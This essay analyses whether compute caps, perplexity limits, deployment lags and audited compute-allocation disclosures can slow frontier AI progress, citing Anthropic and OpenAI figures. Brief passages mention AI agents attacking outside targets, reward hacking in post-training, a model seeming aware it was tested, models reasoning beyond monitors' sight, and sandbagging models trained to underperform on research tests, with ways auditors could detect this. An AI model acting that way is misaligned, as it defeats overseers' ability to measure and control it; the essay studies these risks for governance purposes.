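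Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the principle that the steps that have not been sped up limit the pace of the whole process.

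Anthropic expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it, and then to choosing which experiments to run. The evidence that AI can take over that choice is thin but improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, gave its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate model, which was also given the rest of the session, rated the AI's suggestion against the researcher's. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 was rated better 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 was rated better 64% of the time.

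Anthropic selected those moments because the researcher's choice could have been better, which favours the AI. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A shortage of human judgement is therefore still part of what limits research at Anthropic.

If AI eventually takes over that judgement too, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on how much compute is available, or on how fast AI finds more efficient ways to train and run models. Supporters of compute caps are counting on compute being the constraint, while supporters of limits on research ability worry about the efficiency gains. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much each would matter.

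AI can already produce large efficiency gains on narrow tasks. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is and doesn't carry over to real training runs. But even a much smaller speed-up in real experiments would let researchers run more of them on the same chips.

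### Inputs that grow together

Such gains make the division between labour and compute partly an accounting choice. If an AI system doubles the speed of the code used in experiments, a company could record the result as productive labour or as twice as much useful compute. The chips that run the AI system are also hard to classify, because they are part of research compute but produce labour.

A deeper difficulty is that the two inputs seem to have grown at the same time. Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so a decomposition based on it can't test whether labour can really replace compute. The constant-elasticity formula with equal weights shows why better benchmark data wouldn't help if both inputs had doubled:

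(0.5 × 2^p + 0.5 × 2^p)^(1/p) = 2

Progress doubles whatever the value of p, so a company whose researchers need more chips would have the same record as one whose researchers could easily manage with fewer.

The two companies would respond very differently to a cap. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see what happens when one input changes and the other stays on its earlier trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how a company allocates its compute. Regular figures on these would show whether research compute had grown faster than its earlier trend, replacing Tadepalli's main assumption with a measurement. Researchers could use the figures to estimate p only if a company's labour and compute stopped rising together.

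## Does a limit on training runs hold as algorithms improve?

A training cap leaves developers free to look for more efficient ways to train, so it weakens even if everyone obeys it.

### How fast a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After three years, training methods are 27 times as efficient, so a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with the original methods. To keep capability where it was, the government would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

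How long a cap stays useful depends on how much erosion a government can tolerate. If it can tolerate a tenfold gain in efficiency, the cap lasts for:

years = ln 10 / ln (yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until tenfold erosion | Cap that would hold capability constant after three years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
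| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 FLOP |

Any cap will be effective for less time if AI speeds up research on algorithms. If that research goes twice as fast, efficiency rises ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a cap that would have lasted 2.1 years lasts just over one. Research might also keep getting faster, so that efficiency rises 3-fold in the first year, 9-fold in the second and 27-fold in the third. Efficiency would then rise 729-fold over the three years, and the government would have to lower the cap to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to offset the gain.

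Some methods give their full benefit only in larger runs, which makes caps more effective than the formula implies. But developers can also add capability without a large run, which makes caps less effective.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took much less. The models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training as well as pre-training. McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm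 research, even if training runs grow little.

That number is also the threshold in California's SB 53. McCandlish says that because regulation relied on this threshold alone, it did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

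The disclosure is also a problem for fixed caps. Less than two years after Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a developer could reach the frontier with a tenth of that compute, so the cap would not have restricted most of the year's Claude models.

According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, as long as its internal research is unrestricted. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If he is right, chips still matter, but capping the size of a single run has become a poor way to limit compute.

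However, McCandlish said "most", and the largest models may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having taken more. If, as in Nesov's example, the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods have since tripled effective compute, matching that model would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. Nesov also guesses that the model whose pre-training Anthropic postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

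These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit how companies behave. Developers keep planning bigger runs, so they must expect to gain from them. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would probably still hold back the largest models today, but it would not prevent models that were at the frontier a few months ago.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly 2- to 6-fold a year and that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, with efficiency tripling each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year without a cap and 3-fold with a fixed one. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress considerably, even though better algorithms would make it less restrictive over time.

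The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means algorithms became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. Tadepalli reports a margin of error of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or between 6.3 and 1.8 times a year.

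Later estimates by other methods mostly fall in the same range. Tadepalli cites one based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, it puts algorithmic progress at 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

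Some estimates are higher, but the evidence for them is weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. The compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable because it had so few examples. Tom Davidson of Forethought mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

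Threefold is a fair central figure for the past decade, but most of the data come from before AI did much of the research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before. If better algorithms explain most of that speedup, threefold is now too low.

### Gains that need larger runs

All these rates come from years when training runs were growing, and a cap would stop that growth. To find out how much that matters, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

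They began with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the activation function or the way the model tracks word order. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components cut the compute by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, together cut the compute 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for better data and other untested changes bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

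Scale seems to explain this. When the team trained both designs at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The extrapolated advantage at 2017 compute levels is about 77-fold.

Another change also pays off more in large runs. Developers used to make their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting the balance saves little compute in a small run but more in a large one. For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team multiplies the gains:

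352 (switch to Transformers) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this gain. With only 10^16 FLOP, all the inventions together might give a gain of about 20-fold.

Part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms therefore came from larger training runs. A developer that kept its runs at their 2017 size would have made training about 77 times more efficient by adopting the Transformer. At 2023 budgets, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together made training about 1,300 times more efficient. Under a cap, new methods still help, but their benefit stops growing.

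Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but half of that gain, on a log scale, depends on larger training runs. If a cap held run size fixed, efficiency would rise only 1.7-fold a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability would then fall tenfold in 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

Small tests also understate the benefits of such inventions, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms. This argument supports a limit on experiments more than a training cap. A developer under a training cap could still test methods in runs up to the cap, and it would have no immediate use for methods that help only in larger runs.

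The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the team had to extrapolate a long way to reach 2023 compute budgets. They ran no experiments on data quality, and the reconstruction stops before the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

Other evidence suggests that algorithmic gains depend less on scale. Ho and colleagues tested whether newer algorithms improve faster with scale than older ones and found a negligible effect. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report is also hard to reconcile with small gains at small scale, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and is tiny by today's standards. Better training data may explain some of the difference.

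In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that growth in training runs inflates measured algorithmic progress but thinks the effect is small. Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across eleven years of growth, whereas companies probably compare one year's methods with the previous year's. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The second model would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the 2025 methods, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. When the company tests the new methods at the old run size, they are 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones.

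Davidson asks whether progress can accelerate on fixed hardware, but a training cap also holds run sizes fixed. On these numbers, correcting for scale increases the time it takes for a cap to erode tenfold from 1.9 years to 2.5. This delay is useful but much shorter than the one in the example where half the gain disappears. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the comparison at both run sizes, which would show how much time a cap gains.

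### Capability from outside pre-training

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from this later training and from the shift to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost much more to run. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take about two years to weaken a cap by the same amount.

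OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this partly to OpenAI finding that extra compute helped more in post-training. OpenAI also couldn't yet use as much compute in post-training as it had used to train GPT-4.5. Its projected spending on research compute still nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, to about $9 billion. A regulator enforcing a limit on single runs would have seen a decline while OpenAI's research was expanding.

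A sensible training cap would count post-training as part of the run, but it would still miss the compute a model uses after training. A reasoning model does better on hard problems if it works on them for longer, and a developer can also run many copies and pick the best answer. The developer has to pay for this extra compute on every problem, which makes it an expensive way to serve millions of customers. It is more affordable in AI research, where one good answer can improve every later model. Aguirre's cap covers some of this compute because it applies to each output as well as to training.

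Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The student gains some of what the teacher learned without repeating the teacher's training run. A law that counts only the student's run misses the compute used to train the teacher, which might predate the cap or come from a country without one. Nesov suggests that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 may have been distilled from the larger Mythos. If so, the FLOP used in its own training would understate the compute behind it. Aguirre's counting rule solves this problem, but only when regulators know which model was the teacher.

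By 2024, critics were objecting that compute thresholds treated the size of a training run as a measure of how harmful the model would be. They argued that this relationship is too unstable to regulate by, because a smaller model with better data or post-training can outperform a larger one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, similarly argued that the laws then in preparation largely assumed that capability comes from ever larger pre-training, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

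Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold is only a first filter. This is a good defence of a low threshold such as the EU's, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to run some unnecessary tests. It is a weaker defence of a 10^26 threshold now that most of Anthropic's recent models fall below it. It is no defence of a training cap, because a cap uses compute to decide which models a developer may build.

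### Lowering the cap

One response is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting advanced AI development, called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years to account for better algorithms. Aguirre would let an international agency make similar adjustments.

The agency would first have to know how fast to lower the cap. To offset three years of algorithmic progress, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 1.3 × 10^25 if efficiency doubled each year, or to 4.6 × 10^23 if it grew sixfold each year. The published estimates are consistent with either rate. A cap that falls too slowly lets capability rise, and one that falls too quickly prevents developers from retraining models that people already use. Scale dependence makes the second mistake more likely, because methods that work well in large runs lose some of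 their advantage in smaller ones.

A cap also gets harder to enforce as it falls. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the cap would fall to about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP after ten years. Nine A100 chips could do that much computing in a week at full speed. Governments have little control over runs that small through the supply chain.

Felipecalerof describes the same difficulty as a growing overhang. As hardware and algorithms improve, it gets cheaper to reach the capability the government is trying to prevent, so more companies and countries can reach it. The reward for breaking the limit also grows, because a developer that breaks it can jump further ahead. Eventually the government has to relax the limit or restrict the research that weakens it. Felipecalerof expects the second option to be very damaging, because it could mean restricting what startups and academics may study.

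A cap on effective compute would adjust automatically as algorithms improve. In Davidson's example, training the 2026 model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP but would have taken 10^26 with 2025 methods, so its effective compute measured from 2025 is 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on effective compute would forbid the model, although an ordinary cap at the same number would allow it. Capping effective compute would also remove the advantage that an ordinary cap gives developers with better secret methods.

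Regulators would need to see the new methods and test them against old ones, and the result would depend on which old method they chose. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of growing models that use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each word. The models appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but show no yearly progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is. A law could fix one reference method, but the estimates would become less reliable as that method aged, because nobody would have trained it at anything like the new scale.

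### Limiting perplexity

A government or a group of companies could measure the model instead of counting operations. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post with measurements of the company's own models. Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared basis for safety standards.

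A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or part of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate":

1. Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate".
2. Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability.
3. Do the same for every token in a test text and average the results.

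Log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative natural log of the probability a model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Its perplexity is e^0.69 = 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Before post-training its models, OpenAI tested them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the main proposal. Developers would agree on limits, partly in terms of perplexity, and would cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone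 in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

A limit on perplexity largely solves the problem of better algorithms eroding the limit during pre-training. Better algorithms and larger runs both lower perplexity, so a developer reaches the limit either way, and nobody has to estimate algorithmic efficiency. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins.

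OpenAI may soon reach Pachocki's range. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months.

That rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. On this account, human research is enough to explain the sudden drop, without research done by AI. The drop would also be an example of an overhang, since the company had methods it couldn't yet use in a large run.

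The most serious weakness is that perplexity before post-training can't register what post-training adds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises this objection while agreeing that the measure is an excellent research tool. The comparison below, which 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
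|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The pattern is the same in Anthropic's data, where three successive Claude Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279 while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also worries that a limit could encourage developers to start with smaller models and add much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Four recent Claude models went through post-training at about the same time, and an automated audit found less misaligned behaviour in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the largest model may have behaved better because it also seemed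 the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pre-training can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

A company could also deliberately raise its model's perplexity by changing the end of pre-training in a way that doesn't harm the finished product, since customers don't pay for low perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

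Comparing models from different companies is easier. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token and would make them seem closer to any common limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Larsen and colleagues agree, and think a third party could fairly easily make one test text for all companies.

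They consider a perplexity limit good, "but less good than other pacing proposals". It would slow progress, and companies could add to the standard later. But post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably find ways to build still more capable AI without crossing the limit. This gap weakens the limit as a brake on recursive improvement more than any accounting trick does.

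Larsen and colleagues' other main concern is an overhang of better pre-training methods that companies would keep finding but couldn't fully use. Someone might steal these methods, or a company might use them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pre-training algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar criticism in a reply to Davidmanheim and would rather limit AI research itself, preferably with compute caps and otherwise with deployment lags.

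Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including its general capability and how much it speeds up AI research. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a capability score is harder to manipulate because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. The score also covers post-training. But a developer gets it only after building the model, and it would do no more than a perplexity limit to stop better algorithms from accumulating. A cap on all research compute would slow that accumulation.

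## Which limits can be checked

A cap on research compute can slow the search for better methods only if someone outside the company can tell how much compute goes into that search. Supporters of compute limits see ease of checking as a strength, because a government can count chips, unlike ideas. But a chip count shows only how much research the company could do. To enforce most limits, the government also has to know what the chips are being used for.

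Lifland writes that to check a limit, auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see.

### Training caps

To check a training cap, an inspector needs to know how many operations went into a model:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, and the chips average 40% of that speed. The company reaches a cap of 10^26 operations after 29 days. Purchase records and data center logs show the number of chips, their type and how long they ran. The share of top speed is harder to establish, but a mistake about it has a limited effect. If the chips actually average 50%, the company reaches the cap after 23 days.

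A run of this size occupies a large cluster for weeks, so it would be hard to miss for anyone with access to the site. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few features of AI development that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Outsiders could measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.

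The inspector also has to know which operations to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that vague accounting rules create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for a standard that companies would find hard to game and that wouldn't discourage them from reducing risks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) sorts the gaps in existing thresholds into four groups: fine-tuning, using one model to train another, enlarging an existing model, and compute used when the model runs. Lawmakers can settle many of these questions in advance by writing down what counts. After that, the inspector mostly needs good records of how the company made the model.

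A developer might also split a large run into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this. But a company that owns its data centers has no outside provider, so auditors would have to get the records a cloud provider would have from the company.

If a company broke a training cap, the first public sign might be a model that seemed too good for its declared compute. That sign is getting less reliable as algorithms improve, because a surprisingly good model may have come from a better method.

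### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A research compute cap covers thousands of jobs, and of two jobs with the same electricity meter readings, one may count toward the cap while the other doesn't. Larsen and Dean therefore propose verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, audited reports of what share of a developer's compute goes to each use. The process has four steps.

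**Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry gives the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | owner, code and datasets, jobs and agents it started, the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | account, model, amount of text, whether the output feeds into training |
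| Internal use of models | account, model, amount of text, whether the output feeds into training, research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | owner, model, amount of text, the jobs it watches |

If an AI agent starts an experiment that starts several others, the links between jobs in the log let an auditor trace them all back to the agent. For the three kinds of job that run a finished model, the log also includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. In that case, auditors can see how much text the model processed but not what it was about.

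To calculate what share of its compute goes to research, a company first converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The conversion rate can change that share a lot. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 newer chips for customers. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 33% of the company's compute. If it counts as three, research takes 25%.

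AI systems and people then decide which jobs make AI more capable. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% is idle. If half of that were running experiments, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities research would actually be using 18.5%.

The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be picked.

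If 5% of the compute in this category actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 79% chance of including at least one such project. At 1%, the chance would fall to 26% for a single sample, but a year of samples would almost certainly include one. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

**Audit.** A third party checks the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it in a form that makes false statements punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. They expect executives and boards to check their figures more carefully if mistakes could be punished. Executives might still lie, or employees might hide work from them. A company could also gradually adopt whichever classifications made its numbers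 look best, without anyone deciding to deceive the public.

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. The weak points are incomplete or inaccurate logs, research run on someone else's compute, and capabilities work put in the wrong category. With additional measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. The estimate is for a system nobody has yet run, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

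How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, though still far below the example's 66% before any cap. The AI Futures Project's August plan leaves only 5% for capabilities research, so with the same error the real share could be 11%, more than double the limit. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, 15% becomes only 15.9%, which hardly matters.

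Anthropic has published a few figures of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimates that, from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute and research done by AI used about 12%. The figures so far are Anthropic's own, but it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such measurements.

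### What counts as capabilities work

An auditor with perfect logs still needs a definition. Westover and Sheffield set three tests for one:

1. If companies spend much less compute on the activities it covers, AI progress should slow substantially.
2. This should stay true even if companies change or relabel their work to avoid the definition.
3. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

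Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three, but Westover and Sheffield exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" to leave room for other work. The hardest cases are likely to be at the edges of these exemptions.

A safety team might train a model to find mistakes in code written by other models. The tool could catch sabotage, but the company could also use it to train a better programmer. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, this project counts toward the cap. Westover and Sheffield, who prefer to over-count, would probably count it too.

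A product team might adapt a model to answer questions about one bank's accounts. This looks like narrow product development if it helps only with that service. But if the work also makes the model better at following long instructions, the company could use the same method on its next general model. An auditor would have to judge how widely the improvement applies, and the company knows much more about that than the auditor does.

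Over-counting protects the limit, but safety research would have to compete with capabilities research for the same compute whenever the classification was in doubt. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both exemptions if auditors find them too hard to apply.

They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so auditors can start with the biggest jobs and skip thousands of small ones. This is reasonable while progress depends on large experiments. If AI researchers learn to get more out of small experiments, auditors will have to check smaller jobs too.

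### When is a model doing AI research?

Deployment lags and capability freezes look easier to check, since an auditor can find out when a company finished training a model or how the model scored on a set of benchmarks. But the company is still allowed to sell the new model, test it and use it for bookkeeping, so auditors who find it running on the company's chips have to decide whether it is doing AI research.

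An agent that launches training experiments is easy to classify, but an employee who asks the new model to explain a statistics paper is a harder case. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these decisions "with some iteration". It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Another of its options would allow AI safety research only on the compute set aside for work the company must publish.

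Under a research compute cap, auditors can ignore small jobs. Under a lag they can't, because a researcher might get a valuable idea from a single conversation with a forbidden model. They can, however, ignore even a very large experiment if no forbidden model contributed to it.

A freeze that uses a score has an extra problem. A company could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, so that it stayed below the limit. Kaplan's point that a company would have to sell a worse product or lie offers little protection when only the company's staff use the model. The AI Futures Project suggests some ways to catch such a model:

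- training a copy of it on AI research tasks, to see what it can really do
- having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained a model to underperform
- keeping some of the benchmarks private

Even an honest score can underestimate a model's research ability. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a score were too low, outsiders might notice only when the company's next models arrived sooner than expected.

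### Why a lag needs compute accounting too

Lifland argues that a government can't enforce a deployment lag without tracking every chip, even though the lag places no limit on compute. A model is software, so a company can run it on any suitable chips it can get. If auditors see only nine tenths of those chips, they can't rule out that the forbidden model is doing research on the rest.

Lifland lists what auditors would have to verify:

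- None of the company's internal jobs break the rule by running a restricted model.
- Jobs that the company labels as customer service really do serve customers.
- The company isn't getting AI research back from customers who use the new model, or from a competitor's model.
- The auditors have accounted for all the company's compute.

The same reasoning applies to most other rules. A company could use hidden chips to train a model without the required approval, or to run agents without the required monitoring. Lifland concludes that nearly every way of slowing AI needs verified compute allocation, unless the government turns the chips off. Lifland states medium confidence in the analysis.

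The argument is very strong for the chip inventory but less strong for the rest of the disclosure. To enforce a lag, auditors need to know which model each chip is running and, for restricted models, what the work is for. They don't need to know what share of all compute goes to capabilities research, so they could skip the conversion rates and most of the classification.

A uniform lag, which also delays public release, would be even simpler to check. During the lag, nobody could use the model except for testing that the rule allowed, so any other use auditors found would be a violation.

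Missing chips could do more harm under a lag than under a research compute cap. Suppose a company has a million chips and hides 1% of them. Under a cap, the 10,000 hidden chips could raise the share of its chips used for research by at most one percentage point. Under a lag, the company could use them to secretly run its newest model as an AI researcher. If it would normally run AI researchers on 100,000 chips, the hidden chips could run about a tenth as many, all using the newest model. Their experiments could run openly on the company's other chips, because a lag doesn't restrict experiments. Checking a lag therefore probably requires a more complete chip inventory than checking a research compute cap, though it requires fewer kinds of information.

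### How much of the advantage survives

Training caps keep most of compute's advantage because the inspector measures a physical quantity, and a large violation takes a lot of chips for a long time. Research compute caps keep much less of it because, although the total is still measurable, someone has to judge what each job is for, as they would under a lag.

Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they "seem fairly easy to game". That criticism is fair if it refers to a company's own report of its research share, but less fair to a well-audited limit, because errors have a limited effect. If a company mislabels a twentieth of its compute, its research exceeds the cap by only that amount. Under a lag, by contrast, one wrong decision can let the strongest available model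 work on its successor.

The bluntest rules are the easiest to check. The AI Futures Project's strictest option would require all compute to go to outside customers, so any training run or experiment an auditor found would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Companies could still prepare by generating training data before the rule began.

Leicht expects that when AI progress alarms politicians, they will choose blunt measures like this one, or shut down a laboratory or two, unless somebody offers them something better. Compute accounting could give them milder options, such as a 15% cap, that they couldn't enforce without it.

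### Checks inside one country

A government can send auditors into companies on its own territory, protect employees who report violations, and punish companies that lie. The AI Futures Project thinks that, if the penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would prefer auditors with as much access as privileged employees. It also thinks the US government could start slowing its companies with essentially no further preparation, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

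Current US penalties are mild. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about half an hour of that spending. The EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover would be much harder for a company to ignore.

Whistleblowers are a good safeguard when research takes many people, since a company would need all of them to keep quiet about a secret project. Recursive improvement weakens this safeguard because if AI agents do most of the work, only a few employees may know what a project is for.

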